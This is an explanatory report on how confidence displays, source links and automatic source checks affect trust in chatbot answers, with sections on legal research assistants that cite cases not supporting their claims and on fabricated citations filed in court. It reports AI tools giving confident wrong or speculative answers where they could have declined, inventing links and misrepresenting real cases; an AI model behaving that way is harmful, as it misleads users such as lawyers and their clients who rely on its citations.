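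No participant used a system that hedged in this way. The result is also somewhat inflated, because Steyvers and colleagues picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the score for GPT-3.5 was 65% instead of 69%, which is still better than the 59% for ordinary explanations.

Participants became better at judging the AI's answers, but their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the subjects, and a warning that option C is doubtful does little to help someone who cannot choose between A, B and D. But on a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so it is more disappointing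 that accuracy did not improve in the medical experiment.

Two side effects would matter in a product. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at judging the answers, so a cautious opening may lose some of its effect if a long explanation follows. Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity as what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, but when the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it ended by naming a different option as correct.

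### What people take "confidence" to mean

A percentage looks more exact than a phrase, but people disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about designs that included labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so users didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview. All eight were under 30, so the interviews don't show how common these readings are.

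The same researchers, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Yet asking a chatbot to rate its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They were more likely to look for information online or review the sources.

In the team's experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a simple physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount. The screenshots had various confidence and source indicators, or none, and a high-confidence indicator could appear on a wrong answer.

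People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and of those with a low-confidence indicator at 3.62. The indicators were assigned regardless of whether the answers were right, yet they affected first impressions about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small. Participants could not click a source or ask a follow-up question, and they had no decision to make, so the experiment shows little about whether such indicators prevent mistakes.

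Warren and colleagues then told each participant whether the answer was right. After that, the type of confidence indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust or on overall impressions of the chatbot. This is to be expected, because an indicator is only a clue to whether an answer is correct, and the participants now knew. The result is therefore not evidence that confidence displays are useless.

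Across right and wrong answers together, trust fell more after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41 points), probably in part because high confidence had raised trust to begin with. Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots should lean towards caution, since people punish confident errors severely. They also suggest that confidence indicators had less influence on medical answers, but their tests found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level, so that claim is weak.

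### Whether current models' confidence is good enough to show

In these experiments, doubt led to better answers only when people had a way to check. Accuracy improved in the hedging and shopping experiments, where participants could use a search engine or ask a second question. It did not improve for the multiple-choice participants, who had only their own knowledge. A search panel was not enough in the medical display experiment, where people seem to have relied on the step scores instead of doing some of the checking the scores should have prompted. A confidence display is most likely to help when checking is easy, the display makes it seem necessary, and people do not treat the display as a substitute for it.

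The displayed confidence also has to be accurate enough. Steyvers and colleagues measured the average gap between the models' probabilities and their actual accuracy, and found 10 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 15 for PaLM 2 and 14 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were mostly overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o-mini was somewhat underconfident on trivia. Gaps of this size matter most near the top of the scale. If answers marked 90% are right only 80% of the time, readers see twice as many errors as they were led to expect.

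More recent evidence does not support showing a model's percentages unchecked. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that learners would succeed at individual steps of a problem. Its estimates were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 when it had more context. They were fairly consistent from one run to the next but had almost no relation to which steps the learners got right. These figures do not measure GPT-4.1's confidence in its own answers, but they show that a model can produce consistent estimates that are badly wrong.

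All of these models are now old. The newest models decline many of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, as their low hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' benchmark show, so they are probably better at recognising what they do not know. However, this does not establish that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time.

A company can test its own product's confidence percentages by counting how many answers are correct, much as weather services check their forecasts against what happened. Checking about 400 answers marked 80%, all on the same kind of question, would show the true rate to within about four percentage points. The company would have to repeat the count for each new model and subject. Showing "I'm not sure" on the least certain answers is less demanding, because the model only has to rank its answers roughly by how likely they are to be correct. GPT-4o-mini's whole-answer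 scores came close to doing that on the medical questions, even though they made little sense as percentages.

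## Source links in chatbot answers and what readers do with them

A company commits to less by showing a source link than by showing a confidence percentage, because readers can open the page and judge for themselves. All nine chatbots examined in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) put links in the text of their answers. Links can help if readers open them, or if their presence alone is a useful clue. The next section covers whether the linked pages support the claims.

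### Trust with zero, one and five citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small numeral, and its web address appeared only when a participant hovered over it.

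Some participants got relevant citations. The researchers' website found these by searching Google for the text of ChatGPT's finished answer and taking the top results, so ChatGPT had not drawn on the pages and nobody had checked that they supported the answer. Other participants got random citations, which were links the website had found for someone else's question.

Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between none and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though their figures support this only weakly. In their main analysis, citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a rise of about 0.13 points, which could be chance with this many participants. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings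 as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

Li and Aral (2025) provide better evidence from a much larger experiment. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, they showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 American adults, on nine topics ranging from gun control to vaccine schedules. People trusted the answers more, and were more willing to share them with a friend, when the answers included reference links. Broken and made-up links raised trust as much as valid ones.

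### Trust as not monitoring

Ding and colleagues explain their results with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. For example, a car owner who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of staying to watch. On this account, a citation raises trust because it makes checking possible, whether or not anyone checks, and the people who check are those who trust the answer less.

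The hovering data fit this account. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (about 10%), and 114 of the 197 people who saw citations never hovered over one. People also gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they hovered over. The experiment does not show whether doubt led them to check, as the theory predicts, or whether the addresses caused the doubt. The 10% figure probably overstates how often people checked sources, because hovering revealed only an address and a mouse can cross a citation number by accident. Accidental hovers might also help explain why 58% of people with five citations hovered at least once, compared with 25% of people with one.

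People who hovered over a random citation had a good chance of noticing that it was unrelated to the question, yet their trust in the chatbot's next few answers did not change significantly.

One of Li and Aral's findings doesn't fit the theory well. In their experiment, people with more trust in AI answers also clicked more, although they spent less time evaluating the results. Perhaps many of them clicked out of interest in the subject. The data don't distinguish those clicks from clicks made out of doubt.

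If the theory is right, the reassurance that links give readers is also a reason not to open them. But neither experiment shows that the reassurance did harm. Participants rated their trust without making a decision, and Ding's analysis did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

### When links improved people's answers

Some of the researchers behind the hedging experiment ran a study that did separate them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. A fictional AI system called Theta answered all eight questions and got half of them wrong.

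Theta's answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. Each participant saw each version twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
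|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Opened a link, AI right / wrong | – | – | 28% / 28% | 25% / 22% |
| Rating of the AI's justification (out of 7), AI right / wrong | 2.6 / 2.8 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 4.5 / 3.9 | 6.0 / 5.4 |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a mark should. Since each of the changes from links is an improvement, links would help at any error rate, unlike the warning colour in the earlier worked example.

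However, chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the realistic test is how much links help when added to an explanation. They helped less in that case, lowering agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 77%, about the same level as when Theta gave no explanation.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who left the links closed and about 20% for people who had no links. By these figures, a little over half of the improvement came from the quarter of cases in which someone clicked. Clicking may not have caused all of that improvement, because people who click may be more careful anyway. Even after opening a mostly accurate source, people gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

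### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ding's participants trusted answers more when they had citations, while Kim's became better at rejecting wrong answers. These findings differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. Kim and colleagues also collected ratings, which rose much as Ding's did. When Theta, the chatbot in Kim's study, gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised the rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9, even though participants' agreement with the answer fell from 78% to 68%.

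Source links seem to have reassured the majority of people, who ignored them, while some of the minority who opened one changed their own answers. On average, people rated the justification for the chatbot's wrong answers 4.2 when there were no links, 4.9 when there were links they didn't open, and 4.1 when they opened one. These averages combine answers with and without explanations.

The quality of the links also mattered. Readers could correct an error by following Kim's links, but not by following Ding's random citations.

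The two groups also had different reasons to check. Kim's participants had to give an answer they probably didn't know, with the links as their only permitted help, while Ding's had nothing to decide. Being watched may also encourage checking. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud on video calls while using ChatGPT, and they checked sources in 64% of the cases where it supplied any, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

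Kim's participants saw answers both with and without links, whereas Ding's saw the same number of citations throughout. In their comments, 29 of Kim's participants said they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". This suspicion of answers without links may explain why links raised agreement with correct answers in Kim's study.

Ease of access probably played a part, since Ding's numerals hid the addresses. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested ease of access directly in an experiment where 372 people wrote short essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways. Cards that appeared on hovering made it easy to check a source without interrupting the task. When answers had many citations, a sidebar that lined up each source with its citation led to essays that scored higher for critical thinking. But an automated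 system scored the essays, and participants had to cite at least four sources, so the experiment does not show that a sidebar would get ordinary readers to look at the sources.

### How often people click in everyday use

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of the AI summaries that appeared in their Google searches, 88% cited three or more sources. They clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

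The true click rate may be somewhat higher. The Pew team repeated the searches in April and compared the next page each person had visited with the first three links in the summary (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). This method misses clicks on a fourth link, or on one that Google had since replaced.

Suppose 10,000 people see a summary and 900 of them get a wrong answer, roughly the error rate in Oumi's test of AI Overviews. If 1% of people click on a source whether or not the answer is right, 9 of those 900 will open one. In Kim's experiment, people did click about as often on right answers as on wrong ones. In the medical display experiment, people without a confidence display clicked about twice as often when the AI was wrong. With that ratio and the same overall click rate of 1%, about 17 of the 900 would open a source.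 In either case, more than 880 people would not see a page that might have corrected them.

AI summaries also reduce visits to other pages that could expose a mistake. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,065 people in January and February 2026, using a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from some of them. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search when they could see it and 0.61 when they couldn't. Hiding the overviews didn't change how satisfied people were with their searches.

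There is less evidence on chatbots. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students rarely used the references, even though they had been asked to judge accuracy. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. Students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor references. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links.

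The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a study that found much more checking. In 38% of sessions with an AI Overview, people opened a second source to verify what they saw. This figure counts any second source opened during the session, whereas Pew counted only the summary's own links and only the next page visited. When people left the overview, they often went to Reddit, YouTube or other forums, so a count of source clicks would miss some checking. People also scrolled further on health and finance questions than when looking for coupons, which suggests they take more care when more is at stake.

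### Putting the evidence beside the claim

Few readers open source links, so some designers show them the evidence directly. A result from Kim's experiment suggests this could work. Three of Theta's wrong answers had explanations that contradicted them. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People who saw one of these explanations answered correctly 30% of the time, compared with 17% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. They could find the error without opening a link, though three questions are too few to prove much.

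*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version built for scientists. The system splits a chatbot's answer and the papers it is based on into separate claims. Clicking a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim from a paper, with the sentences that support it. Red cards list relevant claims that the answer left out.

In the test, 26 NASA researchers each did two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with a plainer interface that showed the source passage behind a highlighted sentence. In each task, they had around 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI draft about four papers on Mars exploration.

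The researchers who took part trusted the AI model less with PaperTrail than with the plainer interface, averaging 3.7 out of 7 versus 4.2, a statistically significant difference. But they relied on the draft about as much. On a scale where 1 means that a participant left the draft unchanged, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use.

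Over half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and one participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The layout probably contributed too, because PaperTrail attached its evidence to the chatbot's answers, while participants were editing a separate, unmarked draft. To check a sentence in the draft, they had to ask the chatbot about it, study the annotated answer and go back to the text.

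The measure of reliance was also crude, because it counted changed words. Correcting one false figure would barely change the score, while rewriting a paragraph for style would change it a lot. The experiment therefore shows that people can lose trust in an AI model without editing its work more heavily, but not whether their final texts had fewer errors.

A simpler design had more encouraging results. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that analyses records of website visits and lets users hover over a claim to see how the system derived it. In two online experiments, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with this feature than with no explanation. They rated wrong claims as less accurate when the interface also highlighted the inconsistency. The paper leaves open whether people would also make better decisions.

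### What an unopened link does

A reader who never opens a link learns only that the chatbot provided one, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. On the news questions in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its responses and was right 85% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85% and was right 94% of the time.

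Links are also less common where readers have the most reason to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions and found that 327 had no sources. Overviews were less likely to cite any for longer, more complex and riskier questions.

Source links make answers seem better supported even when readers don't open them. In Kim's experiment, people who left the links closed were no more likely to accept wrong answers than people who had no links, but those links led to reliable pages. Li and Aral found that made-up links raised trust as much as real ones, though they did not test what people then decided.

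A reader can benefit from links that other people open. Oumi could not have measured how often AI Overviews were unsupported if Google had not displayed the sources. A company that expects such audits has a reason to improve its answers.

A link can also help readers who don't open it if its label names the site. Seeing "Facebook" rather than a small numeral beside the opening date of Bob Marley's museum would have given readers a reason to doubt the date.

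## Legal research tools whose citations did not support their claims

Readers seldom open source links, and a link can help them catch an error only if it leads to a page that bears on the claim. American legal research is a good field in which to see how often links lead to pages that don't. Lawyers must support their arguments with earlier court decisions, and the companies that sell access to those decisions now sell AI assistants that link to them.

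### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the legal research market. They launched their AI assistants in late 2023 and early 2024, after a New York lawyer had faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Both companies presented their products as safer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" (hallucinations are false statements by a language model), and a Thomson Reuters executive said that Westlaw's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". That method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the question.

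The LexisNexis promise applies only to "linked" citations. A citation that links to a decision in the company's database cannot be to an invented case, but the decision may not support the sentence that cites it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested the assistants for both failures.

The Stanford and Yale team prepared 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions before testing, so they could not select the ones the tools got wrong.

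The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources for its key claims, incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no citations, and hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and gave the same grade in 85% of cases.

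| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 44% | about 45% |
| Average length in words | 219 | 350 | 175 |

OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers because it searches only the company's practical guides for lawyers.

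These figures are shares of answers, so they don't show what share of links fail. They combine false answers with correct answers that cite the wrong source, and a single error is enough for a long answer to count as a failure. If Lexis+ AI made errors at the same rate per word but wrote answers as long as Westlaw's, about 26% of its answers would contain an error. Length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

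### A real case with the opposite outcome

In one answer, Westlaw's assistant cited *Doo v. Packwood*, a 1968 California decision about a covenant that barred anyone from running a grocery store in a building. According to the assistant, the court found the covenant potentially inequitable and unenforceable. The case is real and concerns such a covenant, but the trial court found it unenforceable and the appeal court reversed that finding. A lawyer who trusted the answer would have cited a decision that helped the other side.

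An invented case is easy to expose because anyone who looks it up finds nothing or a different case. With *Doo*, the link opens, the names match and the subject is right. Searching the page for "unenforceable" could seem to confirm the claim, since an appeal court normally describes the ruling it is reviewing. To catch the error, the reader has to work out which court said what and who won. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

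Some misgrounded claims use words from the source. Westlaw's assistant reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life. The opinion contains nearly those words, but only in describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as still valid and cited the decision that had overturned it.

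Better searching would prevent only some of these errors. Reasoning mistakes contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's assistant and poor retrieval to 20%, so the assistant often had a suitable document but misread it. For Lexis+ AI, reasoning mistakes contributed to 28% and poor retrieval to 47%.

A missing link can also be informative if readers know what it means. LexisNexis told the legal technology site LawSites (2024) that an unlinked citation in Lexis+ AI is one the company could not validate against its own data, and that the product makes this clear. Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software drops citations to cases with a red flag, Westlaw's warning that a decision is no longer good law on some point. If so, it removes the warning and keeps the doubtful claim. Showing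 the citation with its flag would be better.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the audit, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and left out Westlaw's main assistant. Critics called the comparison unfair, and Thomson Reuters said Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching case law. The criticism was reasonable, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the main assistant three times. When the company then let them test it, the assistant hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also gave accurate answers far more often.

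Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. In a statement reprinted by Practice Source, he said the tests used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. He suggested that the audit used types of questions customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately challenging and do not estimate the error rate in everyday use.

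The gap between the company's 90% and the audit's 42% also looks larger than it is, because a quarter of Westlaw's answers in the audit were incomplete rather than wrong. If the remaining 10% of answers in the company's figure were all errors, it would be fairer to compare error rates of 10% and 33%. Even at the lower rate, a lawyer would get one wrong answer in every 10 questions.

LexisNexis said its own analysis had found far fewer hallucinations and that it had released an improved version of Lexis+ AI after the tests. It also used the first version of the audit in its marketing, because Lexis+ AI had outperformed its rival.

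Part of the dispute was over the word "hallucination", which people often use only for fabrications. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, therefore preferred "errors". Under the narrow meaning of "hallucination", a company can truthfully promise hallucination-free links while its product misstates the linked cases.

### Newer tests of legal tools

The audit's error rates are for products from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying them to the later assistants from LexisNexis (Protégé) and Thomson Reuters (CoCounsel).

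*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a given state lets people start a business while drawing benefits. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, whereas answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake and missed 71% of the laws.

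Both scores may be too low. The answer key, a Department of Labor compilation, had gaps. Correcting it raised the score of STARA, a Stanford research tool, from 83% to 92%, but the team did not recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they supplied.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three smaller legal products with lawyers on 200 research questions. LawSites (2025) reported that all four AI products scored within four points of one another. Alexi, one of the vendors, reported 80% accuracy for its product, against 71% for the lawyers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the comparison did not include the market leaders.

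These tests do not show how often the leading assistants now misstate the cases they cite, but there is anecdotal evidence that they still did so in 2025. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle.

### Finding the source of a news article

AI search engines have had trouble with an easier task, naming the article a passage came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an early 2025 test by Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism of eight of them, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which the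 original article appeared in the first three results of a plain Google search.

When the tools could not identify an article, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. The tools invented some links, and other links led to copies of the article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation.

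Readers can usually detect an invented web address by clicking it. A citation to a copy is harder to notice because the text is right, but it credits the wrong outlet, and the copy may lack later corrections.

AI search has changed a lot since then. Newer chatbots score high on news questions, but those scores don't show whether attribution has improved, because answering a question about the news is a different task from tracing a passage to its publisher.

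### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on AI-hallucinated material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from the same month, cites a public tracker with 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions in Charlotin's database in late December 2025. Some of the growth since then may come from older cases added late, and the database can include only cases in which a court noticed the hallucinated material.

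Newer models still hallucinate legal citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document. The experiment did not include the GPT-6 models.

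Most of the reported incidents involve general chatbots, but specialist tools have caused some too. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns briefs drafted with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, was appealing a sentence that the trial judge had increased because of his client's leading role in drug trafficking. A member of his staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

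The main brief attributed three quotations to real legal authorities that did not contain them. It also said that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In another cited case, *United States v. Anthony*, the court did set aside an increase, but over a counting question unrelated to Howe's appeal. The brief quoted that court as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, though he had admitted doing so.

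Howe accepted full responsibility. The judges held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. They denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Three weeks earlier, the same court had imposed $30,000 in sanctions in a case with more than 24 fake citations, according to Mealey's *6th Circuit Sanctions Attorneys $30,000 For AI Errors In COVID-Protest Appeal* (2026) and the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog.

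### What a citation checker can establish

A simple program could have caught Howe's false quotations. An American case citation tells readers where to find the case, so "715 F.3d 975" means page 975 of volume 715 in the third series of the Federal Reporter. A program can look up the citation, check that the case there has the right name, and search its text for the quoted words. But the program needs access to the text. A case missing from a free database may still exist, and many people without a lawyer cannot afford commercial databases.

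Checking whether a case supports an argument is much harder. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support depends on matters such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A decision can state the exact rule that a brief attributes to it and still fail to support the argument because it comes from another state or a later court has overruled it.

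Liu and colleagues tested how well AI models catch citation errors. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs written before ChatGPT's release, and added 300 statements of what a case had decided, most of them false. The best checker, GPT-5 with search tools, reliably spotted non-existent cases and mismatched names. It caught 95% of quotations with a word or two changed, 83% of misrepresented cases and 53% of wrong page references.

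The 83% is less impressive than it looks because 258 of the 300 added statements were false. A checker that flagged all 300 would have caught every error and been right 86% of the time. Across all error types, GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors but flagged too much, and only about 41% of its flags were correct. That 41% is calculated from its F1 score of 55%, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. A few of the flags counted as wrong may have been right, since the checker also found real mistakes in the original briefs. But about a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty, and in a brief with fewer faulty citations, a smaller share of flags would be correct.

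A court filing can pass a quotation check and still misrepresent the cases it cites. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who had to correct a filing because it contained invented quotations. He deleted the quotation marks but did not fix what the filing said about the cases. A program that checks quotations would have found nothing to flag in the new version, but the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

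## Automatic checks against sources: Google's coloured highlights and a quotation matcher

An interface can compare an answer with sources itself and colour each statement according to the result, so that checking doesn't depend on readers opening links. Google offered such a check against the whole web, and a team based mainly in London built one for a fixed collection of 162 documents. The choice of collection matters because a web search can fail to find a true statement for many reasons, while a quotation that appears in none of the documents it could have come from is almost certainly wrong.

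### Google's "Double-check response"

Google launched its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in 2023 with a "Google it" button that sent the user's question to its search engine. In September of that year, Google turned the button into a checker for Bard's answers, at first only those in English (Pinsky, 2023, *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*).

To start a check, the user clicked "Double-check response" under an answer. The screen then showed the stages of the check. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, lists them as "Searching on Google", "Evaluating Gemini's statements" and "Preparing results". When the check finished, some statements changed colour. A 2024 Google help article explained the colours.

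| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The search found content that is probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | The search found content that is probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it was not meant as a fact |

Users could click a coloured statement to see what the search had found. The check skipped code, some tables and any answer that used connected services such as Gmail.

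Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes how a reporter tried Google's highlighting feature on launch day with an answer about the band Radiohead. Many sentences turned green, and these agreed with what the reporter already knew. A sentence crediting the band with six Grammy Awards and nine Brit Awards turned brown, the colour that Google later called orange, because the search had found contradictory information. Radiohead had never won a Brit Award. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product at Google, told Platformer that the company may have created "the first language model that admits it has made a mistake".

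### Why an orange statement may be true

Orange did not always mean a mistake, because Google used it both when it found a page that contradicted a statement and when it found no relevant page. Finding no page is much weaker evidence against a statement than finding one that gives, say, a different number of awards, especially if the statement is about a village choir or something that happened this morning.

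Suppose a chatbot makes 100 factual statements, 10 of them wrong. The search finds similar content for 71 of the statements, including one of the wrong ones, and these turn green. The other 29 turn orange.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds different content | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| Search finds nothing relevant | 18 | 3 | 14% |
| All orange statements | 20 | 9 | 31% |

With separate colours, a hurried reader could find six of the ten errors by looking at eight statements, whereas with a single orange they have to look at 29, most of which are right. In Google's design, readers could tell the two cases apart only by clicking each statement to see what the search had found.

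The green highlight had a different weakness. It meant that Google's search had found similar content, but a page can resemble a statement without supporting it, as the misgrounded legal citations showed.

According to the help article, the page linked to a green statement was also "not necessarily" the one Gemini had used. This may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the statement is true, and an independent page can be better evidence than the original. But linking to a different page hides where a mistake came from. If Gemini took a claim from a satirical website and the search then found a second site that had copied the joke, the reader would see a green sentence and a link to the copy. Searching for support after the answer is finished makes such matches more likely, because a search for a sentence tends to return pages that resemble it.

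The help article gave no figures for how often the colours were right, and Platformer's test covered a single answer. Measuring their accuracy would require checking which statements were true in a few hundred answers and counting the errors under green, orange and no highlight separately. According to Microsoft's entry, the design could reduce over-reliance, but such measures can backfire, and companies should test them with their own users.

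### A check that users had to request

Krawczyk told Platformer that Google did not check every answer automatically because people often use Bard for things like poems and emails, which don't need checking. Though reasonable for poems, this does not explain why Google didn't automatically check factual answers, since the tool could already leave a statement unhighlighted when it was not meant as a fact. The time and cost of the searches may have been part of the reason.

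Google did run the check automatically the first time a teenager asked a fact-based question, according to its *How we’ve created a helpful and responsible Bard experience for teens*, and Techlicious reported the same for users in general. Checking the first answer is a good way to show people that the tool exists, but later answers go unchecked unless they remember to ask.

A button that checks an answer is most useful to people who already doubt it. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that people were more likely to verify AI search results when they doubted their accuracy. Cues encouraging people to verify results did not make them more likely to do so, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. A reporter testing the tool easily found the Radiohead error, but a fan who believed the sentence about the Brit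 Awards would have had little reason to press the button.

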